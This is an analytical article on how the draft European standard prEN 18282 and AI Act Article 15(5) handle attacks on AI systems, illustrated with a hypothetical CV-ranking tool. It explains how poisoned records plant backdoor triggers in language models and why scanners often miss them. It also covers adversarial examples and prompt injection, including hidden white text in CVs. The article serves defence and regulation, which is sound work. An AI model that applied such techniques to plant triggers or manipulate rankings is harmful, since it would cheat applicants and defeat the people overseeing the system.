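# How the draft European standard prEN 18282 treats data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI

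## What Article 15(5) requires and how the draft standard turns it into steps

*prEN 18282* is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 15(5) covers high-risk AI systems, which are those used in ways the Act lists as seriously affecting health, safety or fundamental rights, such as recruitment. It requires these systems to withstand attacks, including those that ordinary IT security does not address, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or crafting inputs that make it fail. The provision is three sentences long and gives no test, threshold or list of defences. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three bodies that the EU recognises for writing European standards, are responsible for supplying the detail.

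The draft dates from May 2026. Anyone can buy the full text, but the free preview stops partway through the definitions. Without buying it, readers can see only the headings and page numbers of Clauses 5 to 12, which contain the procedure.

In a hypothetical example, a company takes a general-purpose language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past job applications and recruiters' decisions, and sells the result to employers as a tool that ranks CVs. Under the Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The applicants, whose CVs the tool reads, are neither.

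### The three sentences of Article 15(5)

The first sentence of Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its "use, outputs or performance". It therefore applies only when there is an attacker. If the CV ranker scores someone badly because a scan was blurred, that falls under Article 15(4), which covers robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

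*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches this division to a distinction from machine-learning research, placing non-adversarial robustness under Article 15(4) and adversarial robustness under Article 15(5). The terms are easy to confuse, because *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working while someone deliberately tries to subvert it, which the 2025 paper's reading treats as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck also find the AI Act inconsistent with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts any event that could damage a system as a cyber threat, whether or not it is malicious.

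Whether a failure counts as a robustness or a cybersecurity problem matters in practice because the Commission ordered separate standards for the two, and a provider has to know which one applies. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not mention cybersecurity.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is ambiguous. An applicant has permission to upload a CV. If she hides text in it that instructs the model to rank her first, she has presumably exceeded that permission, but the wording doesn't make this certain. The draft's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, which CEN-CENELEC took from Recital 76 of the Act, refers instead to "malicious" third parties, so it depends on intention rather than permission. This helps with the applicant, but less with an employee of the provider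 who corrupts the training data, because an insider is not obviously a third party.

The phrase "use, outputs or performance" also leaves it unclear whether Article 15(5) covers attacks on confidentiality. Someone who copies the ranking model, or works out from its answers whose applications it was trained on, changes none of the three. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore reads Article 15 as being more about how systems behave under interference than about theft of the model. Yet the third sentence of Article 15(5) names confidentiality attacks. The draft leans towards including them, since its definition of cybersecurity includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", and a note to its definition of model theft classes that attack as a breach of confidentiality.

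The second sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte, Rateike and Finck criticise "appropriate" as unclear and point out that the paragraph mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) asks for technical and organisational measures. This gap matters for the CV ranker because one of the cheaper protections against corrupted training data is a rule about which staff may add records. CEN-CENELEC's drafters include organisational solutions in the scope and define a measure as a technical or organisational action. But the annex "Recommended organizational controls" is informative, which means it is guidance that nobody has to follow.

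Most of the content of Article 15(5) is in its third sentence, which lists five problems and calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for each of them.

| Target in Article 15(5) | What the draft counts under it | In the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train a model, or data it draws on during use or retrieval | Someone slips doctored applications into the fine-tuning data |
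| Model poisoning | Manipulating parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | The base model arrives with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Small changes to an input that cause seriously wrong behaviour; attacks that make the system behave wrongly on particular inputs | An applicant swaps a few words until the score jumps |
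| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting, inferring or reconstructing training data, parameters or hidden instructions; copying the model | A competitor rebuilds the ranker from its answers |
| Model flaws | Exploitable weaknesses in design, architecture, configuration or implementation | The score keeps rising as an applicant repeats a keyword |

Model flaws fit badly in this list because the other four entries are things an attacker does. A flaw is a condition of the model and, according to the draft, exists independently of any attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck count "model flaws" among the unclear terms. "Detecting" a flaw presumably means finding it before anyone exploits it, which differs from detecting an intrusion.

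The sentence also contains the words "where appropriate", so a provider can leave out a measure that does not suit its system. Since the second sentence already makes everything depend on circumstances and risks, whoever applies the law must make two separate judgements of appropriateness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the neighbouring robustness requirement, found major uncertainty about how much detail the coming standards would add.

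### Why a standard matters, and what the Commission ordered

EU product law has worked in two layers since 1985. As the European Ombudsman describes it, legislation states "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Providers can prove compliance without using these standards, but if a system meets one, the authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to the public side. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that the presumption arises only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard.

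The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a request from 2023, orders standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity as the eighth. Standards in every area must contain specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance. "Where applicable", they must also include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. Because of that qualifier, a standard can omit such criteria if its drafters can argue that the subject does not allow for them.

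The request also defines "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include research that is still experimental, so the recruitment company does not have to adopt a defence that appeared in a paper last month. But where researchers have broken every mature defence and the promising ones are still experimental, a standard can follow the state of the art and still require little.

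The short item on cybersecurity requires the standards to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5) and take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. The item on accuracy is more demanding and sets requirements that have no equivalent for cybersecurity. Providers must choose, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, and the standards must, where justified, offer tools for measuring accuracy against defined levels.

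The draft may not cover "all elements" of Article 15(5). The article's first sentence covers the exploitation of any system vulnerability, which includes an intruder altering the recruitment tool's outputs by entering the company's server through an unpatched web application and swapping the model file. But CEN-CENELEC's introduction confines the draft "exclusively" to AI-specific aspects and places conventional cybersecurity outside its scope. The presumption of conformity extends only to what a standard covers, so the European Commission requires each standard to carry an annex that matches its clauses to the law and lists what the standard leaves out. In the draft this is Annex ZA, which is not in the free preview. The annex must also record where the standard's definitions differ from those in the Act, in which case the Act's prevail. That could matter for data poisoning, because Article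 15(5) mentions only the training data set and the draft adds data that a system retrieves while running.

The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial way around the gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under that article, a high-risk system counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act. ETSI, the third European standards body, has its own standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It brings no presumption of conformity under Article 15(5) because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC alone, although the Commission did tell the drafters to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate.

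In the meantime, providers have national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a cybersecurity guide that explains how a provider might meet Article 15(5). It is part of a series that grew out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme for companies. The guide is not binding, and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

The timetable has slipped more than once. The Commission's deadline for all ten areas was 31 August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that the late AI standards could skip the usual final vote and be published directly after a successful enquiry, the round in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The request expires less than seven weeks later, on 28 February 2027, and the Commission still has to assess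 the finished text before it can cite the standard in the Official Journal.

The legislators have also postponed the law's own dates, giving the late standards as one reason. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for employment AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under a grace period, if the CV ranker is lawfully on the market before that later date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. If the tool is meant for public authorities, however, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

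### The draft's procedure, clause by clause

The draft's contents list has a general clause on the provider's cybersecurity framework and its "required outcomes", followed by a clause for each step. Clause 6 covers the relevant circumstances, Clause 7 vulnerabilities, Clause 8 threats and Clause 9 risks. Clause 10 covers selecting and implementing measures, Clause 11 testing them and Clause 12 documenting the process.

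Under Clause 6, the recruitment company would describe the setting in which the ranker operates and list what needs protection. Annex D, which is binding, covers AI-specific assets. The obvious candidates here are the fine-tuning data, the model's parameters and the hidden scoring instructions. The draft distinguishes an AI system's "environment", the structural and long-term factors around it, from its "circumstances", which it defines as situational and short-term. This is odd because Article 15(5) ties the whole duty to "the relevant circumstances", which can hardly mean only short-term ones.

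The draft covers vulnerabilities before threats, and its headings show that each of these two clauses links to the other and to the measures. Suppose the company retrains its model every month on recruiters' decisions sent back by its customers. Using those decisions unchecked is a vulnerability, and an outsider who takes over a customer's account and plants false decisions is a threat. The company then has to judge whether the two together create a relevant risk, and Clause 9 includes a sub-clause on accepting risks. CEN-CENELEC's introduction adds that the draft creates no separate risk management system; its findings feed into the one the AI Act already requires.

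The draft contains two definitions of risk, which could cause a problem at this step. One repeats the AI Act's definition, which is based on harm, and the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The other, for "cybersecurity risk", comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and measures loss or disruption from an incident. A note to this second definition, based on an older information-security standard, describes threats exploiting vulnerabilities and so causing "harm to an organization". If an applicant tricks the ranker into putting him at the top, the applicants he displaces lose out, but the company may lose nothing and never find out. A provider that worked from the note alone could therefore rate the risk as trivial. However, the draft's introduction does mention harm to fundamental rights, and the full text of Clause 9 may address this.

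Clause 10 turns the third sentence of Article 15(5) into a grid. It has a sub-clause for each of the five targets, and each sub-clause has headings for prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The resulting 25 cells fill about twelve pages, roughly half a page each. The definitions of two of the verbs are public. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. Controlling means limiting and containing the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. In the example of the planted decisions, prevention might mean limiting who can feed data back, and detection might mean watching for customers whose decisions suddenly shift. The company would respond by halting the monthly retraining and resolve the problem by removing the bad records and training again. Control might mean having a recruiter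 review the rankings so that a corrupted model cannot reject people on its own. These measures are illustrations, and the draft's own list may differ.

A sixth sub-clause, 10.6, covers threats related to generative AI models, including large language models. Article 15(5) has no such category. The draft defines two forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that divert it from its intended use. The attacker puts the instructions in their own input in the direct form, and hides them in a document or web page that the system later processes in the indirect form. This could be the most relevant sub-clause for a CV ranker built on a language model, since every CV is a document written by someone with a stake in the outcome. Judging by the page numbers, the sub-clause takes up at most about a page, and its heading has no subdivisions for the five verbs.

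Clause 11 calls for tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, tests of confidentiality and of "model or algorithm exploitation", composite tests, and red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. One heading concerns life cycle triggers, presumably the events that require a new test. Adversarial testing is the only kind of test with sub-headings, one of which covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. Clause 12 follows the earlier steps in order, from circumstances to measures and testing, and ends with the instructions for use that go to deployers.

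### How a provider would know it has done enough

The scope clause states that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal. The introduction sets out four principles for reading the rest of the draft. Principle 1 applies the draft to high-risk systems and allows its use for others. Principle 2 limits it to AI-specific risks and places it alongside other duties such as data governance and human oversight. Principles 3 and 4 qualify the scope clause's claim. Principle 3 notes that techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every kind of system. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in its technical documentation. Principle 4 disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks and refers to proportionate, evidence-based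 mitigation.

Principle 4 seems unobjectionable, since no security standard can guarantee safety. Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with objective criteria. As worded, it requires only a justification for using an alternative measure and does not state that the alternative must achieve as much as the technique it replaces. A more charitable reading is that the criteria apply to the goal and the provider chooses only the means, so an alternative would still have to pass the same test, as is often the case in performance-based standards.

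Whether the charitable reading holds depends largely on Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", whose text is not in the public preview. The contents list shows sub-clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12.1 all beginning on page 39, so the acceptance criteria fill only part of one page. That is enough space for an instruction that providers set and record their own criteria, but very little for pass marks covering five kinds of attack on every type of high-risk system, though some criteria may be in the cells of Clause 10. Providers will look for numbers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for tools like the CV ranker, with questions about which quantitative indicators the provider used for cybersecurity and which thresholds on them mark an appropriate level.

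The provider of a recruitment tool also assesses the tool's conformity itself, with no outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for the areas in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which include employment. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside body, as the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation confirm. Public authorities become involved later, if at all. A national market surveillance authority would normally supervise the CV ranker, but the Commission's AI Office would do so if the company had also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

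The company could therefore conclude that a technique is not reasonably attainable, choose a substitute, write the justification and declare conformity before anyone outside the company has read the justification. If the final standard keeps Principle 3 and the Official Journal cites it without restriction, the company could probably also claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that doubted the substitute would then have to show why it fell short.

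## Poisoned training data and tampered models

The monthly retraining of the CV ranker shows how data poisoning works. Suppose the attacker who has taken over a customer's account wants to sell applicants a guaranteed place at the top of the ranking. He invents a professional certificate and submits a few hundred CVs that mention it, most of them weak, each marked "invite to interview". The records have the same format as genuine ones and go into the next month's fine-tuning data.

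During training, a program compares the model's score for each CV with the recruiter's decision and adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap. The weak CVs marked "invite" produce large gaps. They all mention the certificate, so the adjustments push the model towards a high score whenever the certificate appears. Genuine CVs never mention it, so their scores barely change. The certificate now triggers a backdoor, and anyone who pays the attacker can add it to a CV.

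An attacker who only wanted to damage the ranker could send back random decisions instead. The model would then rank everyone less accurately, and the company would probably notice when it tested the model on applications it had held back from training. That test does not reveal the backdoor, because each held-back CV either lacks the certificate or is labelled with the attacker's false decision.

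### What the law and the draft count as poisoning

The recruiters' decisions are part of the training data set that Article 15(5) protects, since CEN-CENELEC defines fine-tuning data as a subset of training data. The draft also covers data that a system uses or retrieves while running, which matters if the ranker looks up documents, such as an employer's hiring guidelines, before it scores a CV. Someone who can edit the guidelines can change the next ranking without retraining the model, and checks on the training data would never catch it. The repair is also simpler, because the company can restore the document and run the rankings again. The first sentence of Article 15(5) would still apply to this attack because it alters the system's outputs, even though a provider that protected only its training data could argue that it had dealt with data poisoning as the Act describes it.

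Model poisoning is also possible, because the company builds its ranker on a downloaded language model that an attacker could have tampered with. The Act's wording covers this case, since it refers to "pre-trained components used in training". The draft's wider definition would also cover an intruder who edits the finished ranker. According to the Spanish agency's guide mentioned in section 1 (AESIA, 2025), model poisoning usually happens during updates or in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model.

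The two kinds of poisoning can overlap. If the publisher trained the base model on poisoned web pages, the publisher suffered data poisoning, but the recruitment company receives a tampered component. The company cannot inspect the publisher's data, so measures against data poisoning are of little use to it.

CEN-CENELEC separately defines a model deserialization attack. Deserialization rebuilds a saved model in memory from its file. Some file formats can contain code, which runs when someone loads the model. The draft gives embedded scripts and custom layers as examples. An ordinary backdoor is a pattern in the model's numbers and can act only through the model's outputs, so a backdoored ranker can at worst misrank people. Code that runs on loading can do anything the loading program has permission to do, such as copying every application on the server. Such code is also easier to guard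 against, because a company can scan files for it, insist on formats that store only numbers, or load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. The attack has no heading of its own in Clause 10, so the measures against it may be under model poisoning or model flaws.

### Why a maximum percentage of bad data would not work

Two sets of experiments count against limiting bad training data to some small percentage, which would be an obvious rule for a standard.

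Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

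Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the CV ranker. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones.

The figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

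Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the model fine-tuned on only these examples never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and was zero when all of it was.

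Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal what the hidden trait belongs to, since the name and the number task always appear together. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the trigger. They express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples that closely match them (q = 1) raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), adding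 more of them does not change L.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, where clean images raised the backdoor's success from 9.8% to 60.5%. Besides the classifier, though, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, using poison they had made themselves. Their results also differ from those of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data had little effect either way. One possible reason is that the Llama fine-tuning sets always included harmful requests without the trigger, so they already contained the contrast between requests with and without it.

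If a standard allowed 0.1% bad records, a company with 100,000 records could have 100 bad ones and a company with 10 million could have 10,000, although an attacker may need no more in the larger dataset than in the smaller one. The 13-billion-parameter model acquired its backdoor when the share of bad records was about 1/600 of this limit. A company over the limit could also comply by adding clean CVs, which might have no effect on the backdoor or might strengthen it. To count its bad records accurately, a company would have to identify them, and it would then delete them anyway.

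Capping the number of records each customer account can contribute fits the evidence better, because it limits how many an attacker can plant, though an attacker with several accounts could still get round the cap. Clarke and colleagues' results also suggest that if a company tests each customer's monthly batch by training a trial model on that batch alone, it could miss records that create a backdoor once combined with the rest of the data.

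### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Researchers in 2026 have had partial success at finding backdoors after training. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, generates text from a suspect model, which may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

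The scanner's approach is weaker when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. A CV ranker's trigger could likewise be a writing style.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three automated searches never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. Testing a list of about 24,000 candidate strings did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had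 put the trigger on the list. This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is among the strings being tested, which is much easier than finding it without such a list.

Another option is to screen inputs while the system runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) detects triggered prompts in models that use downloaded adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. On known types of attack, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, the CV ranker would wrongly reject about 34 of every 1,000 honest applications, so a person would need to review the rejections.

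Better tools may not close the gap entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

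One kind of backdoor adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which only the key's holder can produce, and works with any model. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the clean version, but the proof doesn't cover someone who examines its code. In the other kind, the firm training the model runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even a defender with the full model and the training data has no efficient way to tell the model from a clean one.

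This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the attacker controls the training. The proofs cover only two simple types of model, neither of which is a large language model.

An attacker who can only plant records has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, such as "invite" or "reject". If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. But the defender first needs examples known to set off the backdoor. The result therefore helps a company work out the trigger once it has discovered an attack, but does little to help it discover the attack.

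So the supplier of a model could be harder to guard against than a hostile customer. If a standard required providers to show that a purchased model has no backdoor, there might be no test that could show it. The draft adds the words "Impact limitation" to its "control" heading under model poisoning, but not to the one under data poisoning. Limiting the damage is sensible where detection may fail.

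### Outvoting the poison

A company can also limit the effect of poisoned records without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which a fixed formula assigns each training record to one of several separate parts, based on the record's content. The company trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every case.

Suppose 250 models each classify a CV, and 160 vote "invite", 60 vote "reject" and 30 vote "refer to a recruiter". A planted record enters only one model's training data, so it can change at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from "invite" to "reject", which cuts the lead of 100 by two. After 49 such changes, "invite" still wins by 111 to 109. A fiftieth ties the vote at 110 each, and a tie-break rule fixed in advance decides the outcome. The decision is therefore guaranteed against 49 or 50 planted records, depending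 on that rule, whatever the records contain. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only about 25 altered records.

The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. In the table, a "guarantee" is the number of changes that can be made with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

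| Number of models | Accuracy | Guarantee (records added or removed) | Total training time on one GPU | Accuracy if only labels can be false | Guarantee (false labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | about 75 minutes | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | about 145 minutes | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | None | about 300 minutes | 89.02% | 392 |

With 250 models, the guarantee typically covered five records, so the vote of 160 to 60 is a favourable case. An accuracy of 55.65% would also be hard to reconcile with Article 15's separate requirement for appropriate accuracy. The much better results in the last two columns apply when an attacker can falsify labels but not the underlying data, so every model can learn general features from all of it. For the CV ranker, that would cover false decisions about real applicants, but not the invented CVs in the earlier example.

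*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) finds that, if a conjecture about the limits of such defences holds, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. The method's guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. That condition fails if all 250 models start from the same tampered base model, since one backdoor could then control every vote.

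Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the idea to models that write text. They could guarantee that an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the data would not make the model issue particular harmful tool calls, which are instructions to other software. In backdoor tests, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But running many models for each answer is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker leave the delay as an open problem.

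### What a standard can check

It is easier to check how a company handles its data and models than whether a given model is clean. AESIA's guide gives an idea of the measures that might come under the headings of Clauses 10.1 and 10.2, on data and model poisoning. It recommends keeping every data source under version control, with a record of who changed what. An assessor could pick 50 training records at random and ask the company to trace each one to a customer account and a date. Being able to trace records would not stop the attacker with the hijacked account, whose records look authorised, but it would let the company find and remove everything he sent.

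AESIA also recommends access rules for data and models. An assessor can check these by comparing the people who are allowed to add training records with those who need to, and by trying to add a record without permission.

The guide advises providers to keep an inventory of components and to validate models downloaded from the internet before using them. A standard could also require signed files. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the publisher signed it, but it gives no protection if the publisher planted a backdoor or trained the model on poisoned data.

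Some of AESIA's other measures are weaker against backdoors. AESIA suggests rejecting data that lowers the model's accuracy, but backdoor records do not have to lower it. It also suggests removing statistical outliers, though it warns against deleting valid but extreme data. In recruitment, such data could belong to people with unusual careers. AESIA suggests looking for backdoors in models by scanning code and running penetration tests, in which testers attack the system. A code scan might catch a deserialization attack, but it cannot detect a backdoor in the model's numerical weights.

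If the company discovers poisoning, the safest repair is to restore a copy of the data from before the attack and retrain from a base model it trusts. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is less reliable. The German-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded only slowly under such training, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. A standard could require the company to keep dated copies and rehearse a full restoration.

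Clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", takes up less than a page, judging by the contents list. One useful test would be to attack a copy of the company's own training process. The company could plant 50, 250 and 1,000 records with a harmless trigger, then measure how many get past its checks, how many are needed for the backdoor to work, and how long the company takes to notice the attack and restore the model. It should train on the full mixture of planted and genuine data, given what Clarke and colleagues found about testing poison alone. A standard could set a pass mark for each measurement.

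The results would hold only for the kinds of trigger and behaviour that the company tried. In the German experiments, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples and another a few thousand. The test could not show that the ranker on sale is free of someone else's backdoor, because the testers know only their own trigger. It would also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model before the company added its own data.

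## Adversarial examples, prompt injection and model flaws

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the model can still choose what to submit to it. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image classifiers, where it has a precise form. Let f be the classifier, x an image, and e a budget that limits how much the attacker may change the image. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d for which

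‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The bars stand for the size of the change d, which researchers measure in several ways. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift every value in the image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so within an L2 budget the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

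To find d, the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image in small steps to increase the error. Whenever d exceeds the budget, the attacker trims it to fit.

Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where y is the correct label, L is the model's error and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer part adjusts the model to do well on the images after those changes. Training then takes much longer, because every adjustment requires a fresh round of attacks.

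RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how well this works on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Levine and Feizi used. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when a set of attacks alters each one within the 8/255 budget.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
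| Current leader, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model's developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. Even so, for about 20 of every 100 test images, the model gets the original right but fails after an attacker makes a change that a person would barely notice.

The table also understates the loss of accuracy, because its ordinary model is less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones across four such tests. The most robust model in each test was between 4.0 and 21.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of its year. Since Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy, a provider cannot simply choose the most robust model available.

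### A guarantee within a radius

Robust accuracy can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this by giving a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the recruitment company also sells a tool that labels scanned certificates "genuine" or "forged". It makes many copies of each scan, adds random noise to every pixel, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the result, where

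R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here s is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If s = 0.5 and the tool labels 90% of noisy copies "genuine" and 10% "forged", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is enough to change each of 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps out of 255. The method works because the added noise is much larger than the attacker's change and masks it. In practice the company has to estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance, set in advance, that the guarantee is wrong.

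The guarantee is that the label stays the same, so a forgery the tool already accepts stays accepted. It also covers only changes of L2 size below 0.64. Rotating the scan by two degrees could alter thousands of pixels and far exceed that limit, even though the certificate would look the same to a recruiter. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. When *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several measures of size, the worst-case gap averaged 23.5 percentage points.

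Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with larger photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they could guarantee correct answers for 12% of images, and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

### Hidden text and the word "small"

CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives artificial noise on an image as an illustration. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a perturbation or set a limit on it, but a provider could do both for images.

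It is much less clear what "small" would mean for a CV. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the score should change, whereas rephrasing the whole document may change none of the facts. An applicant can also hide a paragraph of white text on a white background, which a recruiter cannot see but which may add a tenth to the text the model receives.

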